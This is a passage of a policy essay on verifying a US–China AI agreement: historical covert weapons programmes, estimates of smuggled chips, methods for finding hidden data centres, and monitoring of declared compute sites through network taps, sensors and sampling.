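The best-known guarded programme in China is developing machines that make chips. Chan told Congress that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build its own semiconductor supply chain, and that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest features on advanced chips, and export controls keep China from buying them from their only maker, the Dutch company ASML. Reuters revealed the prototype in December 2025 and reported that some recruits worked at the laboratory under false names.

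Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. If the machine eventually works, China could make many more chips that don't appear in foreign sales records. So a programme that breaks no agreement today could still make a future agreement harder to check. The Chinese government would say, with some justification, that American export controls had left it no choice.

An honest government might also refuse inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. The problem is serious for AI in general, because the same chips can serve customers, soldiers and researchers. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence alone. They suggest, for example, that a state could keep its large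 training clusters away from the chips that run its military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military chips. Neither the United States nor China has announced a plan to separate them.

### Earlier programmes that governments hid

Known cases give some idea of how long a government can keep a forbidden or doubtful programme secret, but they are a biased sample because they exclude programmes that were never discovered.

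The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on germ weapons. From 1973 it did much of this work under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The details emerged after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The programme had stayed largely hidden for about 17 years before Pasechnik defected, longer than the 14 years that Plan A's Chinese project would need.

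Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too, and that President Richard Nixon's ending of the American programme in 1969 was a trick. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed this until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. American deception may have contributed to the belief. The FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about chemical weapons, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that some of this information also concerned biological weapons and encouraged the Soviet effort.

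In the inequality, r was high even though the rival was complying. It is less clear that suspicion caused the programme. The Soviet military wanted the weapons anyway, and an American threat was a convenient reason to keep funding them. According to Alibek, officials wanted the report on the 1991 tour to say that the Americans still had a programme, whatever the visitors had seen. If he is right, inspections can fail to reassure a government whose agencies benefit from suspicion.

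A secret AI project would differ from the Soviet germ weapons programme mainly in its equipment. A germ weapons factory looks much like a vaccine plant and uses little power, while half a million AI chips need a large electricity supply and come from a few manufacturers. The Soviet programme was more vulnerable to leaks, however, because it needed tens of thousands of workers. An AI project might need a few hundred, and fewer still if AI systems did most of the research.

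American secrecy under the same convention was much smaller in scale. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several classified biodefence projects, the earliest begun in 1997. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it without live germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered. The United States had left the projects out of its yearly declarations to the other parties.

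Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that the convention bans weapons designed to deliver germs, whatever the purpose. The American officials probably did not think they were cheating, a possibility the inequality leaves out. A classified team that trained a dangerous AI system to study defences against it could make the same argument. The comparison fails on size, because a few researchers with a small budget can learn something useful about a germ bomb, but a frontier AI project that small would achieve little. Buying parts for one small factory in Nevada raised no alarm, whereas an order for half a million chips probably would.

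Iran hid its enrichment of uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. It had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspections, but in 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had concealed a centrifuge programme for 18 years. An Iranian exile group had exposed the large plant at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors later found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had refurbished the building before letting them take samples.

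A smaller enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, became public in September 2009. Western intelligence agencies had watched the site for years. Iran told the inspectors about it only days before the American, British and French leaders announced it, apparently because Iran had learned that they knew. Iran said that Natanz was under threat of military attack and that it wanted a plant that could keep operating if Natanz were destroyed. Whether or not that was the whole reason, Fordow shows how a threat of attack can give a government both a motive and an excuse to build in secret.

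Uranium leaves evidence that AI does not. Inspectors can swab a building and find uranium particles years after the centrifuges are gone, but a chip used for a secret training run and then wiped may look like any other chip. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and compare the total with a country's records, whereas copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged. Punishment is also less certain. Iran faced stronger states that could punish it with sanctions and eventually bombs, but the United States and China would have to enforce an agreement against each other, which makes the penalty in the inequality much harder to guarantee.

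## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Counting chips is the closest equivalent to weighing uranium in nuclear inspections. Factories record how many chips they make, so an inspector who can match most of them to known owners learns how many are left over. That number limits how large a hidden project could be but doesn't reveal where it is. Inspectors can locate a project by searching for the buildings that house the chips, but if they find nothing, there may still be a site that was too small to recognise.

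### Counting from the factory

Counting chips requires figures from only a few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins the chips to their memory. If inspectors tracked every new chip from these firms to a declared data centre, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

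Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody can currently build a frontier chip factory in secret, because such a plant is too large and complex. The guarded laboratory in Shenzhen is a reason to keep checking, but it has only a prototype machine, which is far from a working factory.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traces 15.7 million to an owning company. (The unit is probably H100e, since Epoch AI estimated sales of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

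The one million missing chips are a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which could be that large only if every missing chip had gone to the same owner. If ten groups held equal shares, the largest cluster would have 100,000 chips.

The limit is only as accurate as the production figures. If the true total were 10 percent higher, at 22.2 million, the number of missing chips would triple to about three million. The limit also does not cover chips with a known owner, such as those an agency might secretly rent from a cloud company.

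A million chips is about 5 percent of the total. Plan A expects 200 million H100e in 2029, and 5 percent of that would be 10 million, almost seven times its median estimate for a Chinese covert project. To rule out a project of the median size, governments would have to trace far more chips than outside researchers can, but they could demand customer records that those researchers never see.

Location verification lets a regulator check from a distance where a chip is, which cannot be inferred from who owns it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in the method among US policymakers. In one version, the chip signs a reply to a message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 1,000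 kilometres of the server. This is precise enough to show that a chip in Malaysia has not moved to Inner Mongolia, but not to identify the building it is in. The method also depends on protecting the chip's signing key, and older chips may lack the necessary security features.

### What the smuggling estimates measure

Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of compute into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the researchers made two estimates, one from the chips leaving legal channels and one from the chips on sale in China.

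For the first estimate, the researchers added up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that, one involving staff of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

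The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share assumed to come to light. Epoch AI put that share at about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If allegations covering 200,000 H100e were true, a share of 25 percent would imply a total of 800,000, while 80 percent would imply 250,000 and 10 percent would imply two million. Epoch AI's own inputs gave a median of 530,000.

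The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent because both draw on press investigations and share several cases.

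Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for the same two years. It counts physical chips and is probably close to Epoch AI's estimate, which has a median of 466,000 physical chips. Epoch AI's figure is higher in H100 equivalents because many of those chips are more powerful than an H100.

The Megaspeed case has changed since Epoch AI published its report in April. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips it had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the publicly alleged total behind the first estimate falls by almost 40 percent. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it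 had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers, and Grunewald cites claims about other shipments that came too late for Epoch AI to include. An audit by the seller evidently doesn't settle such a dispute, because the seller has a commercial interest in the answer.

In absolute numbers, the smuggling estimates cover much the same range as Plan A's covert project, from the 500,000 H100e in its scenario to its median estimate of 1.5 million. As a share of the world's compute, the smuggling estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's lowest estimate, 290,000, was 1.4 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, which is the top of Plan A's range for what China could divert. Epoch AI's median was about 3 percent.

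Plan A's figures are not quite comparable with recent smuggling, because they exclude diversion that the United States could prove, and some of the recent smuggling has already led to criminal charges. Plan A also assumes much better tracking than exists today. Still, if tracking has not improved a great deal by 2028, Plan A's upper figure looks too low.

### Smuggled chips that Beijing can see

Smugglers who hide chips from American officials do not necessarily hide them from Beijing. Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes permit documents in which operators told Chinese authorities that they intended to use restricted H100 and H200 chips, though they may not have obtained them.

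Most buyers of banned chips seem to want them for ordinary business. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI is renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an online alcohol seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the servers support a company whose models anyone can download, and the chain of owners looks more like an improvised market than a state programme.

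Some of the chips do go to the Chinese state. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. But 56 chips would hardly help a covert project with half a million chips, and the purchases appeared in government procurement records.

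The 660,000 smuggled H100e are therefore better thought of as a stock that the Chinese government could take chips from, or report if an agreement began, than as the size of an existing secret project. Reporting them might be difficult, because the owners would fear confiscation and the government might not know where every chip was. An agreement could make reporting easier by promising that owners who came forward would keep their chips, under monitoring.

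### How small a site can searchers find?

Detection gets much harder as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten rated several methods at four sizes of facility, first assuming that the operator isn't trying to hide it. The sizes correspond to about 100 megawatts, 10 megawatts, 1 megawatt and 100 kilowatts, since an H100e needs roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server.

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | Access needed |
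|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | None |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Help from utilities |
| Documents, staff and informants | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Varies |

If the operator does try to hide the site, the first three methods work only partly at 100,000 H100e and fail at 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of concealment is very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers who rely on public information.

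Plan A's Chinese project has five times as many chips as the largest site in the table, so searchers would have a reasonable chance of finding it if it were all in one place. Spreading it over many sites would give them more chances to find part of it. If 50 sites held 10,000 H100e each and searchers had a 5 percent chance of finding each one, they would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. At 1 percent per site, that falls to about 39 percent. Both figures assume that the chances of finding each site are independent. Finding one site would not reveal how many others there were.

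Some proposed agreements depend on finding much smaller sites. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would ban clusters that do more than 10^20 calculations a second, and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban those above 10^19. An H100 does about 10^15, so the limits are roughly 100,000 and 10,000 H100s. Satellites could help enforce both. But the two proposals also require licences for clusters about a hundredth as large, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty requires monitoring above 16 H100s. No method in the table reliably finds hidden sites that small. Two of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including Aguirre's, contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

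### Power and heat

Electricity records show how much power a customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use less at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. A utility can easily notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Customers drawing 1 megawatt include large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and those drawing 100 kilowatts include millions of American businesses. The records can produce a list of places to check, but only if utilities share them, and a foreign government would normally need an agreement to obtain them.

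Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and the cooling equipment is the best external sign of a data centre. 10,000 H100e can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need large chillers or an array of cooling towers. Only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a large array beside a small building is suspicious.

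Smaller sites lack this clue. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket or hotel, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can support. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that cooling capacity can be twice or half what its model estimates, depending on how fast the fans run. A site estimated at 100 megawatts could therefore be between 50 and 200 megawatts, or about 50,000 to 200,000 H100e. This estimate is precise enough to tell a large project from a small one, but not to check whether a declared site has a few thousand extra chips.

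### Construction and satellite images

A large data centre is easiest to notice during construction. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's site at Horinger. The images show that data centres had replaced villages across three zones. From this and other evidence, they estimated that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computing equipment. Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's, so the campus would be equivalent to fewer Nvidia H100s than the same power could run.

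Their study shows that outsiders can measure a large Chinese site without anyone's permission. It is weaker evidence that they could find a secret one, because Huawei publishes documents about its equipment and the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several, because company publications alone do not reliably show what gets built.

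Much of the evidence that satellites can find 10-megawatt sites comes from one computer program, written by Joshua Clymer, which classifies buildings in images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But classifying an image of a data centre is easier than searching a country for one. Epoch AI told 404 Media's readers that its own search may miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. An open-source search may therefore start to miss sites at around 100 megawatts, ten times the program's threshold.

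False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a program wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand, and analysts run it on images of a million industrial buildings. They would have to rule out about 1,000 buildings to find perhaps one secret site. If electricity records ruled out nine in ten of these, 100 would be left. Inspectors with a right to visit could manage that many, but it would be a lot for spies.

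Seismic sensors placed near a suspected site can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even if the machinery is underground, where cameras can't see it. Because they only work at close range, they can help confirm a suspicion but don't help to search a whole country. Intercepting communications is less promising, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

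### Following purchases

Buyers of chips, transformers and cooling equipment leave invoices, customs entries and contracts. These can reveal quantities far too small for a satellite to detect, such as the 56 chips in the procurement records. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

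Those shipments were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. Public records can reveal a small purchase but miss an enormous one, so the amount investigators find is a poor guide to the total.

Comparing chip purchases with data centre capacity can work better. In the Supermicro case, according to Grunewald, a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who had both figures could have asked where the servers were going. Inspectors could run the same check on every large buyer if chip companies reported their customers and the customers reported their sites.

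### Data centres on the seabed

Some people worry that a state could hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether anyone could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100e there. It concludes that this is technically feasible, but only for a well-resourced state willing to accept high costs and long delays for secrecy. It considers hidden sites on land considerably more likely.

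Power and cooling would be manageable. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and existing submarine cables carry more than that. The main difficulty is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix network faults by reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fibre, which they can't do in a sealed capsule on the seabed.

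Past experiments with underwater data centres were somewhat encouraging, but tiny. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. The module used 240 kilowatts and contained none of the graphics chips used for AI. The cluster in the study would need more than 600 times as much power. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

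Ordinary satellite cameras and radar cannot see a working underwater cluster, and Teague and colleagues think thermal cameras would probably detect its heat only in shallow, calm water. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick this up, probably inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably need an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm the source of the sound.

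The study found that construction and maintenance would give the best signs. The capsules need pressure vessels like those made in submarine yards, and perhaps 20 to 30 yards worldwide could build them. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the necessary power cables. Most of these ships can be tracked by the transponders that commercial ships carry, and radar satellites can help spot a ship whose transponder is off. Unusual output at a yard, an unexplained cable job, or ships that keep returning to the same patch of sea for repairs would be worth investigating.

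If a state had finished building before the agreement began, only the repair visits would be left to detect. The study therefore suggests that the parties could allow each other to place listening devices and conduct underwater surveys along their coasts. A refusal would raise suspicion, though navies would have another reason to refuse, because the same devices could track submarines.

### What each country could find out alone

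Each government can photograph the other's territory from orbit without permission, and open-source analysts have already mapped sites in both countries. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so Chinese analysts would find many data centres there without much trouble but would struggle to work out which one held a secret project. American analysts would have fewer large sites to examine in China, but also less published information to guide them.

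Each government controls access to its own airspace, coastal waters and electricity records, so an agreement could require both to grant each other the same access. Until then, China would probably learn more about American electricity use from official statistics than the United States could learn about China's. The United States, however, has longer experience of listening for submarines. Its old network of seabed microphones can pick up faint sounds hundreds of kilometres away in deep water, but it would be much less useful in the shallow water where existing underwater data centres sit.

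The two countries differ most in what they can learn from the supply chain. Nvidia and Micron are American, and TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML are based in places that depend heavily on American protection or cooperation. Washington can ask these firms about sales to China, but Beijing has no comparable way to check sales to the United States. American prosecutors and export officials also investigate smuggling, and those investigations uncovered much of the evidence behind Epoch AI's estimate. A US agency could buy chips legally, so Chinese analysts could not use smuggling cases to estimate a secret American stock in the same way.

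The American advantage will shrink if Huawei and its suppliers make more of China's chips, because the production records will then be in China. Each side would need access to factories that the other controls or influences. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that chip tracking works but do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Memory deliveries could give China a partial check on American chip figures. Advanced AI chips need fast memory from one of three companies, two of them South Korean. South Korea would have to agree, but if the three companies let Chinese inspectors see their deliveries, the inspectors could estimate how many chips Nvidia could have made and compare that with the number it reported selling.

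## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Even if every chip were counted, a government could still cheat by running forbidden work in a declared data centre. A project with 500,000 H100e would need only 1 in 40 of the chips that China might have in 2029, or 1 in 288 of those that the United States might have. At a declared site, the team would have an innocent explanation for its electricity, cooling and staff, and it could replace worn-out chips without smuggling. To detect the project, the other country would have to find out what the chips were computing.

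### Accounting for a site's work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for verifiers. The first is to confirm that AI chips are being used as declared and that those uses are allowed. The second is to confirm that there is no large undeclared use, at either known or hidden sites.

Suppose the United States declares that a site spent June answering customers' questions with a model that had passed agreed safety tests. Chinese verifiers would need evidence that this model produced the answers, that it had passed the tests, and that producing the answers used nearly all of the site's computing capacity.

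*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls that last step compute accounting. A site with 100,000 H100e can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If confirmed work used 70 million, the other 2 million are unexplained, which is equivalent to about 2,800 chips running secretly all month. That is far too little for a leading project, but at 40 percent of peak speed it would be enough for a training run almost three times as large as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows.

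### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. They focus on work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so as to leave smaller users alone.

| Layer | What it records | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs and models the chip ran | Partly on sale, but not ready for whole training runs |
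| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a site | Pilot systems |
| Sensors outside the chips | Electric current, power and similar signals | Early tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | What staff say when inspectors ask | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted signals reveal | Already in use |

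According to Baker and colleagues, a complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, and several layers would cover each other's weaknesses. Three independent layers that each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a project would together have an 88 percent chance. But the three layers that depend on people are not fully independent, because a government that picked a small and loyal team would weaken all of them at once.

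Chip security features could eventually give the most precise evidence. A chip with "confidential computing" runs a program in a sealed area and signs a statement of what it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged in April that Nvidia's version suited checks on a single chip but not on a full frontier training run. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Nvidia had documented the feature for two generations of chips, but that none of the four vendors it examined offered it through their AI services. Even with better products, China would have to trust that Nvidia had not given the US government a way to forge the signatures, and the United States would have to trust that Huawei had not done the same for the Chinese government.

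In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that could be ready in about a year, including checks on whether buyers use exported chips for prohibited purposes. They think these checks could also help monitor a future international agreement. But they designed them for American export controls, so the US government would learn about chips abroad, while China would learn nothing about chips in the United States.

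Scher and Thiergart point out that, for now, physical access can often make up for missing technology. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work to check it. If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, they can have the operator switch those chips off.

### Plan A's monitored sites

Plan A's auditors would also check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment at declared sites. Some sites would train new models. At others, the equipment would let the chips run existing models (inference) but make training a large new model impractically slow.

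The method relies on chips exchanging much more data during training than when answering users' questions. A data centre usually has a very fast network that links its racks of chips during training, and a slower one that carries users' questions and the answers. Plan A proposes removing the fast network between racks and capping the speed of the slower one. If the cap were 10 megabytes a second, which should be enough for text, a rack would need almost 28 hours to send a single update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. Ordinary training exchanges updates many times an hour.

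Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the speed of links between groups of chips especially promising, because inspectors would need physical access to the site but no access to its code. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to anything else. They warn that researchers are getting better at training models across poorly connected sites, so a cap that works today may need tightening later.

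Plan A adds network taps, whose recordings let verifiers rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. It also proposes periodically wiping the chips' memory so that a hidden training run could not build on its earlier progress. To prove a wipe, the operator fills the memory with random data and the verifier asks for random parts of it back. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for a group of servers' fast memory and hours for their built-in drives. A 40-minute wipe would take up 2.8 percent of a site's working time if done daily and 0.4 percent if done weekly.

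*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment is one or two years from being ready. Alexander recently recommended grants to organisations developing it, so the estimate is informed but not disinterested. Alexander doesn't say how much the equipment would cost. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

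Delay could cost more than the monitoring equipment. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a site with 100,000 chips contains $3 billion of hardware, so monitoring would cost at most $300 million under Cankaya's limit. If the operator had to switch the chips off for six months while engineers prepared a monitored site, it would lose about $880 million in rent at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Governments that expect to sign a deal therefore have good reason to buy the equipment in advance.

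### Prototypes and tests in 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. The hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves.

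Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway should make it very hard to send a secretly trained model out of the site unnoticed, though it would not directly stop anyone from training one there. It works only if guards and inspectors ensure that no other cable or transmitter connects the chips to the outside.

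It is uncertain whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps in time. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that only runs existing models.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published in November, reports the most encouraging test of electrical sensors. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection program learned from permitted work alone and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson tried to hide in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

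A large data centre would be a much harder test. If 100,000 chips each set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure comes from a single alarm, too few to estimate the rate well, but the system would clearly need some way to combine signals from many chips. The model in the experiment also had only 168 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model. The program needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work, too. When the recording left out one kind of work, the program raised alarms almost constantly on that kind, which at least showed that something was wrong. With a corrupted recording, it could miss hidden training and raise no alarm.

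Kimpson describes two other experiments from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, in which programs learned from labelled examples of training. The programs classified ordinary work with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Detection fell as low as 43 percent against some attempts at concealment they had not seen before, although Gargiulo and Kulp raised their result to at least 98 percent by adding another test.

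A power meter for the whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip, and would reveal less about the work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this approach. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that is absent from the paper's model of inference.

### How many checks are enough?

Verifiers need to rerun only a small sample of a site's work. If a fraction f of the work breaks the rules, and they check n random pieces perfectly, their chance of catching at least one violation is

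1 − (1 − f)^n

Each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on permitted work, so the chance that n checks all miss a violation is (1 − f)^n. If f is 0.1 percent, about 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching a violation, and about 9,200 give a 99.99 percent chance. For a given f, the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site, so 9,200 are enough whether it handles a million requests a day or a billion.

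The same percentage means different amounts of computing in the two countries. In 2029, 0.1 percent would be about 144,000 H100e in the United States and 20,000 in China. To limit the United States to 20,000 as well, Chinese verifiers would have to detect a fraction of about 0.014 percent. That takes roughly 66,000 checks for the same confidence, which is still little work for a computer. If random checks worked this well, undeclared sites would be the bigger worry, because a search for hidden chips might miss 2.2 million H100e in the United States and 300,000 in China.

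A team that used 1 percent of a site for one month would account for only 0.08 percent of the site's work that year, so verifiers should draw a full sample every month.

In practice, verifiers will miss some of the violations they examine. If they recognise only half, they need about 18,400 checks instead of 9,200. They must also choose pieces at random, and only after the operator has committed to a complete record, because an operator who knew their choices in advance could keep violations out of those pieces. Work disguised as permitted use could pass inspection however many pieces the verifiers examined.

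More checks also produce more false alarms. If one check in 10,000 wrongly flags honest work, 9,200 checks have a 60 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests, so an honest rerun may not match unless the operator records the grouping. A software fault or a cosmic ray can also cause a mismatch. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every error as a violation, but that a cheat could blame violations on technical faults if the verifier dismissed every error.

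### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Verifiers who rerun a piece of work need the original data, which may include model weights, customers' messages or military plans. Neither government would want its rival to see these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted, confidential ways to check claims about AI could help limit international tension.

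Cankaya's design tries to keep the data inside the site. A network tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Only the operator keeps the data, but it cannot secretly change the data later because both governments receive the hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into isolated computers in the same building. These computers rerun the work and report little more than whether it passed.

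Each government would still have to trust the equipment. The United States might suspect that a Chinese tap was sending out more than hashes, and China might suspect that an American computer would approve forbidden work. If the two countries designed and built the devices together, each could inspect the plans, the factory and the finished product. CIVET, a precedent from nuclear arms control, used simple hardware and jointly developed software to analyse radiation from warheads, and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

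Cankaya doubts that joint construction would work for anything as complex as an AI chip. A saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. After three decades of trying, nuclear researchers have built only extremely simple electronics that both sides can trust.

Cankaya would instead have each country bring its own computer and a third party supply another. All three would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room unless all three computers produced the same one. The two countries would jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two. With a splitter, the operator can see everything a foreign tap sends out and recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

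This reduces leaks but cannot prevent them all. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit secret signals from the monitored servers to kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a 20-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than three minutes. The room where foreign computers handle the data therefore needs much stricter protection than the rest of the site. Even a deliberate malfunction there could signal one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

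Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the special room unnecessary, because they show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. They are slow to produce. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a proof for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one chip. Checking only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out with 95 percent confidence that more than 0.028 percent of requests were violations. Larger models would need more chips, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

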